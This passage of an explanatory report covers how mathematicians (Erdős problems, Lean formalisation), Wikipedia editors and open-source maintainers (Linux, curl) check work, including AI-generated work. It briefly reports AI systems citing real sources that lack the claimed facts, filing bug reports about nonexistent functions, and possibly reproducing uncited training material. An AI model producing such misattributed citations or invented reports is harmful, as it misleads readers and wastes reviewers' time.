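A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but people would still have had to find five new results among the other 63. Feng and colleagues report that this search was the longest and hardest part of the project. They had earlier counted nine new solutions, and they warn that even five may be too many. An AI system may also reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it. The team checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of direct copying, but could not rule out that the model had reproduced something it absorbed in training.

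### Problem 124 and its two versions

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev left Aristotle running overnight on several open problems. He woke to an email saying it had solved problem 124. Lean had accepted the proof, but the problem had two versions.

Both start with a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. The values of 1/(d − 1) for each base d must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The aim is to write whole numbers as sums of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

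- **The harder version**, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, for any chosen k of at least 1. The bases must have no common factor. Can every sufficiently large number still be written this way?
- **The easier version**, which Erdős asked alone in two collections from 1997, also allows d⁰, which is 1. Each base therefore supplies a 1. Can every sufficiently large number be written this way?

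The easier version has a short proof, which takes the powers in order of size. If the powers taken so far add up to S and can make every number up to S, and the next power, x, is at most S + 1, then including x makes every number up to S + x possible. So it is enough to show that x never exceeds S + 1.

For each base d, let dᵉ be the first power not yet taken. The powers of d already taken add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1). This is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), because x is the smallest power left. Summing over the bases gives S ≥ x − 1, since the values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

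The argument fails at the first step for the harder version. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and no 1s, the smallest power is 3, and you can't make 5 or 6. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop, and the proof of the easier version doesn't help answer it.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed. But he thought few people had ever worked on it, and suggested that Erdős might have meant to pose the harder version and miswritten it. The site has since changed the problem's wording. Noticing Erdős's possible mistake required knowing about the 1996 paper, because comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would not have revealed it.

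Sometimes even the original source is wrong. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as the site stated it, and the site had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that Erdős's wording was flawed. AI can help find such faults. When Alexeev tried to formalise a known counterexample with a parameter of 212 to problem 56, Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2, which worked because the published conjecture had left out an assumption.

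### Proofs too long to read

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked. No human has read such a paper, he said, and "no human is going to read it". The posters often can't judge the work. Price says he can't verify the solutions he gets from models, but Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

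One response is to ask for a formal proof first. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Emily Riehl defended a proposal to require formal verification of AI-generated mathematics. Others replied that formal verification was too hard for most authors and that requiring it would encourage people to hide their use of AI.

The first objection soon became much weaker. In July 2026 a colleague sent Kevin Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, Buzzard says he checked the 1,076-line file in less than five minutes. He confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and matched his colleague's claim, and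 that the proof compiled.

### A counterexample in 1.2 million lines

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model found arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even an ε this small refutes the conjecture, because it does not shrink as n grows.

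People checked this proof before Lean did. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Nine mathematicians, including Litt, then published a simplified proof with their comments. Not all nine checked it in detail. Gowers, for one, wrote that he lacked the background to do so. Victor Wang thought checking had gone smoothly because the argument took only a few pages, and people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood noted that the AI-written paper did not cite closely related earlier work.

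Three formalisations followed within six weeks, and each proved something different:

| Date in 2026 | What Lean confirmed |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | The counterexample exists if a deep theorem in number theory is true |
| 11 June | For every constant C, some arrangements have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs |
| 26 June | Some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0, with nothing assumed beyond the usual axioms |

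The company Logical Intelligence produced the first, and announced in *Aleph Prover* that it had formally verified the result. Buzzard and a colleague looked at the code and saw that it assumed the deep theorem, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Mathematicians already accepted that theorem, so the assumption was reasonable, but a reader of the announcement could easily have missed it.

The second formalisation took AI systems one working day. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false — formalized* describes it as a formalisation of Levent Alpöge's one-page argument, which refutes the conjecture exactly as Erdős wrote it in 1946. Alpöge's result is weaker than OpenAI's because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

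Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, completed the third by directing the company's Sol model. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, more than half as much code as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years. Buzzard ran the code in isolation, since Lean files can contain commands that damage a computer, and found that it did prove the hard number theory it needed.

As with proofs registered on Palomar, readers only have to check the statement. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison gives a short formal version that specifies the ordinary distance between points. Mathlib also has a simpler type for pairs of real numbers, on which distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. The result would be trivial under that definition. If half of the n points were on each of two vertical lines one unit apart, all within a height of one unit, every pair across the lines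 would be at distance 1, giving n²/4 pairs.

The formal proof is also a poor way to learn why the conjecture fails. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the benchmark that includes Morrison's statement, explicitly does not require readable or reusable code. People who want to use the idea will mostly read the nine mathematicians' few pages.

### An audit of ten more results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further results in mathematics and computer science, with Lean proofs of the main theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined what human readers had established about the results, using 18 reports and later research. It found no confirmed error in any main result.

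In an early report on chapter 6, the reviewers wrongly objected to a formula about the probability of success. In the PDF, one symbol had a bar over it, which made it the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text had dropped the bar. The reviewers withdrew the objection.

They had more serious reservations about chapter 8, which proves an inequality about the volume of geometric shapes. One asked for minor revisions. Another found several steps too compressed for a reader to verify independently, but did not identify an error. Since Lean had accepted a formal version, these doubts concern the written argument more than the truth of the theorem.

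Sienicki and Sienicki did not try to reconstruct all ten proofs. Some of the reports they relied on accepted difficult estimates without rederiving them, and three chapters had only one report each. They also organised the review project, contributed to its reports and used AI to help write the audit, so the audit isn't independent.

Another researcher later announced a stronger theorem than chapter 7's result on the difficulty of a problem about grids of points. If that theorem is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's result follows from it. The reviewers accepted the proofs in chapter 5 but wanted a clearer distinction between what was new and the established methods it used.

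### Which solutions matter

The number of problems that AI has solved depends on what one counts. At the end of January 2026, a paper by Feng and colleagues listed eight that language models had fully solved on their own and three that the models had partly solved. Elsewhere, it includes one of the eight, problem 281, among results that people later found in the literature.

In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The site's total of solved problems rose from 483 in January to 565 in August, but the increase includes human solutions and old proofs people had rediscovered.

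A count also gives obscure and famous problems equal weight. Feng and colleagues thought none of their five new solutions deserved a research paper of its own. Bloom says many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, numbers 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183, and calls their solution a watershed.

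Experts have also valued some amateurs' solutions. Price's work with AI on problem 1196 led to a paper with Tao and other mathematicians. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*) that the people who had studied the problem had all taken a slightly wrong turn at the start.

Experts can make some of these judgements before any AI system starts work. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 open problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He selected or reviewed their formal statements, and Lean checks the answers. The benchmark also records failures, which companies' announcements usually leave out. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. Bloom only has to judge each problem once, however many attempts are made, but people would still need to read a successful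 proof to explain what was new in it.

The site depends on people who enjoy the problems, and AI has made the problems less appealing to some experts. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no longer any point. Tao has stepped back from the site's community to get other work done. Van Doorn still takes part, and spends much of his time turning AI-written proofs into simpler ones that other people can read.

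## Wikipedia: checking after publication

On the Erdős problems website, a claimed solution gets little credit until other people have checked it. Wikipedia, by contrast, publishes most edits as soon as somebody saves them, and volunteers look for the bad ones afterwards. They can wait because undoing an edit takes one click, which is usually less effort than making it.

### One bad edit and the people who might catch it

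Suppose somebody opens the article on a small-town bridge and changes the year it opened from 1932 to 1923, without giving a source.

Page protection could have prevented this. Administrators, experienced editors chosen by the community, can let only more established accounts edit a page that attracts trouble. One level requires an account to be four days old and have ten edits, and a stricter one requires 30 days and 500 edits. But few people vandalise articles about bridges, so anyone can edit this one.

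A bot called ClueBot NG scores the edit next. It learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as good, and it reverts any edit that scores above a threshold. Its operators set that threshold by limiting the share of good edits the bot may wrongly revert. If the limit were one in 1,000, the bot would have to let doubtful cases through to stay within it. It would probably catch someone who replaced the article with an insult, but it might miss two swapped digits because they look like an ordinary correction.

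Volunteers also monitor a feed of recent changes, often with programs that show the old and new text side by side. If a new account changes a date to 1923 without explanation, a volunteer may question the edit, or may let it pass because the date is plausible.

Watchlists provide the next chance to catch the mistake. Any registered editor can keep a list of articles and see each change to them. Somebody who knows the bridge would probably spot the wrong year, but an obscure article may have no active watchers. The mistake then stays until a reader notices it.

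Whoever finds the mistake can fix it quickly, even years later. The page history keeps every version and the account that saved it, so an editor can restore the old year and check that account's other edits for similar changes. Under Wikipedia's sourcing rule, anyone who adds or restores a claim must show that a reliable source supports it, so the editor doesn't have to prove that the bridge did not open in 1923.

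New articles also go through a check called patrol, in which trusted editors look at each page and either mark it as acceptable or flag a problem.

### What editors catch, and what survives

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) report in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the Wikipedia bot ClueBot NG reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, in a median time of five seconds. They add that fully automatic tools catch only the most blatant cases.

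Hoaxes are a harder test because their authors want them to look genuine. For *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Kumar, West and Leskovec studied 21,218 articles that editors had identified as hoaxes and deleted. Patrol was fast, reaching 80% of all new articles within an hour of their creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but the rest took much longer to find:

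| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

A hoax that lasted a day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Patrol gives somebody a reason to look at every new page, but after that, checking depends on whoever happens to read it.

The table includes only hoaxes that editors eventually found, so the true share that survives for more than a year must be higher if any remain undiscovered. Some were still undiscovered when Kumar and colleagues ran their own hoax classifier over Wikipedia's history. It identified an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been up for six years and 11 months. Kumar and colleagues also left out false statements in otherwise genuine articles, such as the wrong year for the bridge, which are harder to find and count.

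Most hoaxes had few readers. Those that survived at least a week had a median of three views a day, although 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, received Wikipedia's "good article" status and kept it for five years.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people can recognise a hoax by reading it. They showed raters 320 pairs of articles, one a hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax. The raters, who could not search the web or follow links, were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was right 86% of the time on the same pairs.

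The classifier did better because it used the creator's earlier edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the page existed, which the raters couldn't see. Most genuine articles came from people with many previous edits, while hoaxes tended to come from accounts registered for the purpose. A version that used only an article's appearance scored 47%, no better than chance, because the researchers had matched the hoaxes and genuine articles on features such as length and formatting.

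The raters still relied on appearance. They suspected short articles with few links, and the hoaxes that fooled them most were about 2.7 times as long as those they found easy. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which collects 311 hoax articles, likewise attributes the difficulty of spotting hoaxes to their adherence to Wikipedia's style guidelines. Patrollers should do better than these raters because they can check sources and look up an author's record, though both checks take longer than reading the page.

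### How fast rejection drove newcomers away

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had started treating them worse. They and some Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of a random sample of newcomers, without seeing when each had joined.

The share of newcomers who acted in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed about the same. What happened to those good-faith newcomers changed much more over the following year:

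| Good-faith newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a first-session edit reverted | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Most of the reverts seemed to happen because newcomers misunderstood the community's norms. An experienced editor could have rewritten a clumsy paragraph, but the new tools made it much quicker to reject the edit. By 2010, tools accounted for 40% of the reverts of good-faith newcomers' edits.

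By custom, Wikipedia editors whose edits are reverted should raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did so, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Huggle, a program designed to revert edits as fast as possible, replied only 7% of the time on average. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, and none of the major bots could reply.

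Halfaker and colleagues found that newcomers were less likely to stay if someone reverted their first edits, and less likely still if that person used a tool. The study was observational, and the extra effect of tools on good-faith newcomers was hard to estimate precisely. Other things were changing too. For example, articles that were already long were getting harder to improve. But newcomers' quality declined too early to explain why so many more of them left in 2007.

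Reverting edits can therefore do a lot of harm even when the error rate is low. Reverting one mediocre edit loses little content, but it may drive away a newcomer who might have made thousands of good edits. Reviewers could reject an AI agent's work without this risk, but only if they could reliably tell it apart from a newcomer's.

### AI text with convincing citations

Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English site, by its own count. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said at a panel described in the organization's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that AI has weakened the signals editors use to decide whom to trust, such as coherent writing. AI also makes it easy for people who want to promote something to write in a neutral, encyclopedic tone.

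For *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. Most of the edits that staff later reverted had seemed acceptable on a quick reading, and Wiki Education understood the problems only after trying to verify the information. Typically, a believable sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information.

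Someone checking the bridge article would have to find the cited local history, look for the opening date, and perhaps read a whole chapter to confirm the date wasn't there. An invented book title would be much quicker to rule out. Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that matching a particular claim to a particular source is where they usually fail.

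In a Hacker News discussion of the report, one reader objected that Wikipedia citations have always had this problem, and that Wiki Education had investigated only articles flagged as possible AI. The objection is fair, because Wiki Education would have to run the same checks on human-written articles to show how much worse AI text is. The results still show that a quick reading misses many faults in AI text.

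A Wikipedia sentence can match its source exactly and still be false if the source is wrong. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports on work with Next, a French news outlet that had identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of those sites.

AI can help editors decide where to look. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for facts that contradict each other and shows possible conflicts to visitors through a browser extension. If the article on a town says its bridge opened in 1932 and another article gives a different date, they can't both be right. Someone still has to check an original source to find out which is wrong, and CLAIRE cannot detect an error that every article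 repeats.

A tool that compared each claim with its cited source would address the most common problem more directly. Wiki Education says in a follow-up report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, that it is looking for one that would work across Wikipedia. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a volunteer has already built a tool of this kind, but it makes mistakes too.

### Rules that save editors from checking every sentence

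Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Pasting in a chatbot's unchecked answer breaks that contract. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explains that older policies on sourcing and copyright already applied to such text. But applying them sentence by sentence was slow. Between August 2025 and June 2026, editors adopted rules that let them act with less work.

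**Speedy deletion.** Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. The criteria for speedy deletion list the kinds of pages that can skip this discussion because they have no practical chance of surviving it. In August 2025 editors added a criterion, G15, for AI-generated pages that nobody has reviewed.

The test covers mistakes that a person would have fixed if they had read the page properly. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of a page that still contains the words "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Citations to nonexistent papers also count, as do sources on an unrelated subject, such as beetle research in an article about computer science. An administrator can often confirm one of these mistakes in a minute or two without checking the rest of the page.

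An AI detector's score, however high, isn't enough for a page to qualify under the rule. This keeps the rule narrow and leaves out many bad pages. 林 describes an article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, in which AI-written passages cited real German and French sources. Someone had to read the sources to discover that they were off topic and that the French one was about a different species.

**The ban on AI-written text.** In November 2025 editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison, against using language models to create new articles from scratch. It did not cover additions to existing articles. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, administrators received more and more reports about AI over the following months, and editors struggled to keep up.

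On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia replaced a narrower rule with a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Separate guidance covers translation from other language editions.

Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Earlier that month, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, warned that an agent can run all day and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses AI. The German-language Wikipedia had approved its own ban in February, with nearly two-thirds of participants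 in favour, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

The rule concerns how a contributor produced the text, so even an accurate passage can break it. This saves time when a contributor admits to pasting in a chatbot's work, because editors can remove it without first arguing about which sentences might be worth keeping. When the contributor denies it, editors have to look for evidence, which may take longer than checking the text.

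**Presumptive removal.** By June 2026 editors also had a rule for people with a record of using AI. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, they may revert a series of such a person's edits without reviewing each one. For this, the person must meet at least one of four conditions:

- Administrators have blocked them for using AI.
- They are inactive, having made no more than five edits to articles in the last 30 days.
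- They have disclosed their use of AI and agreed to a clean-up.
- Editors on a public noticeboard have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.

Before an inactive person's edits can be removed, they must also match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Editors must therefore work out when the person started using AI, and they can rule out almost anything from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A blocked person must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must have no appeal in progress.

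Suppose somebody has added 200 passages in this way and checking the sources for each takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. Under the guideline, editors can examine a sample, discuss it once and remove the rest. Anyone who thinks a passage is good can restore it after checking it and its sources, and then takes responsibility for it. Beyond the sample, editors therefore spend the 15 minutes only on passages that somebody wants to keep.

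A whole article can also be deleted this way if the person is its only significant contributor. An editor tags it, and if nobody removes the tag within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions apply and deletes it. Anyone can ask for it to be restored, provided they promptly do the same checking.

Wikipedia already took a similar approach to people who had repeatedly copied copyrighted text. The hoax study also supports judging contributors by their record, since the creator's edit history was among the most useful information for its classifier. But someone who opens a new account for each article leaves very little record, so editors have to check the page itself.

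### Wrong accusations and lost edits

Wikipedia's own style makes it easy to wrongly accuse editors of using AI. Volunteers often cite em dashes as evidence of AI, but Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* quotes the objection that Wikipedia's style is to use them. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and finding it "bruising" to seek a remedy. This is one side of a continuing dispute, but Wikipedia could lose a valuable contributor through such a mistake, as it lost newcomers through reverts in 2007.

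To prevent such mistakes, the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. It directs editors to consider the person's recent edits and whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing treats style as a reason to look for deeper problems and warns that removing only the signs could make those problems harder to detect.

Detectors may identify AI text better than human impressions of style do. When Wiki Education tested Pangram on years of student work, it flagged nothing from before late 2022, which suggests few false alarms on that kind of writing. But even a correct flag can lead people to blame the wrong person. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some flags on students' work came from AI text already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing.

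Presumptive removal will also delete some accurate edits, because editors don't try to separate good passages from bad ones. Anyone can restore the good ones, but someone first has to notice that they are missing. This is more likely for a popular article than for an obscure one, where the AI text may have been the only information available. No one has published a count of the good passages editors have removed or restored under the rule, so the loss to readers is unknown. The argument for accepting this loss is that no one had checked those passages either, and readers had no way to tell which were right.

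Editors also cannot fully enforce the ban. Programs called humanizers rewrite AI text to avoid detection, and Wiki Education expects them to improve. People can also misuse the exceptions. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation called OKA that paid contractors to translate articles and told them to paste text into popular chatbots. OKA instructed them not to change content without checking that the AI's version was correct, but hallucinations still got through.

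David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the ban isn't strict enough. But stricter wording would do little about people who hide their AI use. The ban mainly works on people who follow rules once they know them, and on those who leave obvious evidence. Someone who secretly uses AI but checks every claim against its source may never be caught, and probably does little damage. A careless user who hides the signs is more of a problem, because editors can find the errors only by reading the sources.

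### Why undoing an edit works better than undoing deployed code

Wikipedia requires more checking before actions that are harder to undo. Anyone can reverse an ordinary edit, so most edits need no approval. Only administrators can restore a deleted page, so deletion needs a discussion unless a narrower procedure applies. Reversibility also helps to justify presumptive removal, since the removed text stays in the page history and an editor can restore it if the removal was a mistake.

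Reverting a bad edit also ends most of its harm. If the bridge article has three readers a day and the wrong year stays up for ten days, about 30 people see it. After the correction, readers see 1932. Few other articles will have used the date, so editors rarely have to correct it elsewhere.

Some harm spreads beyond Wikipedia. At least one nonfiction book presented "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal Australian god, as real before editors found the hoax in 2015. Correcting an article doesn't fix books that have already repeated the error, and a false claim about a living person can damage their reputation before anyone removes it. Ross warned that chatbots now pick up new edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles targets for manipulation.

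Harm of this kind is much more common with software. If a faulty update lets an attacker copy a company's customer records, restoring the previous version closes the security hole but does not get the records back. If an update writes wrong values into a database, they stay there after engineers remove the update. Removing it may also break other code that has come to depend on it.

A fault in software may also be harder to notice. Anyone who knows the bridge can see that the year is wrong, but users of a program rarely see its code, and a security flaw may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it. Open-source maintainers therefore try to find faults before they accept a change, and several projects have limited AI-generated patches because they receive too many to check in time.

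## Open-source software: code review in the Linux kernel, curl and other projects

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and propose a change to it. Maintainers review these changes and also handle reports of flaws in code they accepted years ago. AI has increased both kinds of work.

### One patch on its way into Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks and combines more than 10,000 changes from around 2,000 developers. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, decides what goes in but can read only a small part of it. He relies on the maintainers of subsystems such as networking and memory management, and they often rely on other maintainers below them.

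For example, a function might reserve memory for a table and then for a buffer, but return without releasing the table's memory if the second reservation fails. To correct this small memory leak, a developer writes a fix, called a patch, runs a script that checks its style, and emails it to the memory-management mailing list. The email includes a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the developer certifies that they have the right to contribute the code.

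Automated services try to build the kernel with the patch in many configurations. A reviewer notices that the function has another early exit with the same leak, so the developer sends a second version, and the reviewer replies with a "Reviewed-by" line. Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management, adds the patch to a testing branch with his own sign-off. Every working day, a project called linux-next combines this branch with several hundred others, which exposes conflicts between them. When the next release opens for changes, Morton asks Torvalds to take the whole collection, and Torvalds usually trusts Morton's judgement. About seven weeks of testing follow.

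The sign-offs record who handled the patch on its way into the kernel. They certify its origin, not its correctness, but Torvalds can use them to find out whom to ask when something breaks. If the patch causes a crash, the commit that repairs the problem includes a "Fixes" line identifying the patch. Kernel developers therefore have an unusually good record of what reviewers missed.

In 2021 Linux kernel developers rechecked 435 patches they had previously accepted from the University of Minnesota. Researchers there had sent deliberately flawed patches under false names to see whether reviewers would catch them. None of the flawed patches got in, but developers no longer trusted the university. Of the 435 earlier patches, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and later patches had already repaired another 25, according to the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. About 15% had passed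 review with a fault, although their authors had apparently acted in good faith.

### What code reviewers find

Finding bugs is a smaller part of code review than most people expect. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied teams at Microsoft. Developers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects. Twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read. These comments help whoever has to change the code later, but maintainers who rely on review mainly to catch bugs will find fewer than they expect.

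Reviewers find fewer defects when they read quickly. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of reviews. Cohen recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Part of the effect may be that people read simple code faster, and Cohen's company sold review software. But if these limits are roughly right, the 1,200-line pull request that DataFusion's reviewers sent back would have taken about three hours to read properly, spread over several sittings.

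Two other studies looked at bugs found after changes were merged. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) compared components of three open-source projects and estimated that those with low participation in review had up to five more defects after release than similar components with high participation. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko et al., 2015) traced bug fixes at Mozilla back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, and concluded that 54% of reviewed changes had introduced at least one. This kind of tracing can identify the wrong change, so the true figure may be lower. The two results are compatible, since review can prevent many bugs and still miss many others.

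### Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is the best-known counterexample. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. If an attacker sent the word "bird" and claimed it was 60,000 characters long, the server returned "bird" followed by almost 60,000 characters of whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. To fix the flaw, developers only had to make OpenSSL check the stated length.

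A member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the faulty code and accepted it at the end of 2011. The code was public for more than two years before engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but the project had only about one full-time developer, and few other people read its code closely. The flaw also caused no visible trouble, because ordinary programs state the correct length. Raymond's claim is much more convincing for bugs that users run into.

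A contributor calling themselves Jia Tan deliberately planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. The project had one overworked volunteer maintainer. Jia Tan started sending useful patches in 2021 and gradually earned enough trust to become a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing hidden code that could have given an attacker access to many servers. That March a database developer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. Freund investigated and found the backdoor before most Linux distributions had sent the affected versions to ordinary users.

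Public code helped Freund confirm his suspicion, but it was the delay that made him suspicious, not anything in the code. A more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed. The case also shows that when projects give people more authority as their record grows, as both the kernel and Mathlib do, a patient person can build a good record in order to misuse the authority it earns. AI would probably make this easier, since one person could use it to run several helpful accounts for years.

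### curl: paying for false reports

Daniel Stenberg started curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, almost thirty years ago. It runs in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 curl began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

Language models made it easy to produce a report that looked like it deserved a reward. One report described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code that relied on a function that did not exist. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% identified a genuine vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. Even with three people spending half an hour each, reviewing 20 reports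 to find one real vulnerability took 30 person-hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The curl team first tried to change how reporters behaved. It asked them to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score for invalid reports, but this matters little to someone with a new account. Publicly shaming people helped a bit. Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee for each report but thought it would be hostile in a project that wanted to be open to everyone.

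By early 2026, slop made up 30–70% of submissions, according to slides from a talk by Stenberg. The team ended the bounty at the end of January and moved reporting to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the move a mistake, partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports. Reporting returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### curl: too many accurate reports

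The reports that arrived from March were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, says that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities rose to 15–16%, at least as high as before AI reports became common. Nearly all reporters still used AI, and there were more reports than ever:

| When | Reports | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | 5% genuine vulnerabilities |
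| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% genuine vulnerabilities |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | 12 vulnerabilities confirmed halfway through a release cycle |
| Late October 2026 | About ten a day for several days | 13 vulnerabilities confirmed for the next release |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one batch from Anthropic | 11% genuine vulnerabilities, 80% ordinary bugs |

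Removing the rewards probably discouraged some of the worst reporters, since submissions fell sharply straight afterwards. But it can't explain why the remaining reports became so much more accurate, because maintainers of other projects saw the same change, including those of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and, according to etn.se's *New problem*, glibc, Vim and Node.js. Better models are a more likely explanation.

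AI tools are good at finding the kind of flaw that caused Heartbleed, because they don't need a user to run into it first. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and posts from the same month, Stenberg credits several AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The tools can detect code that doesn't do what the comment beside it describes, and they can check configurations the team has no other way to analyse.

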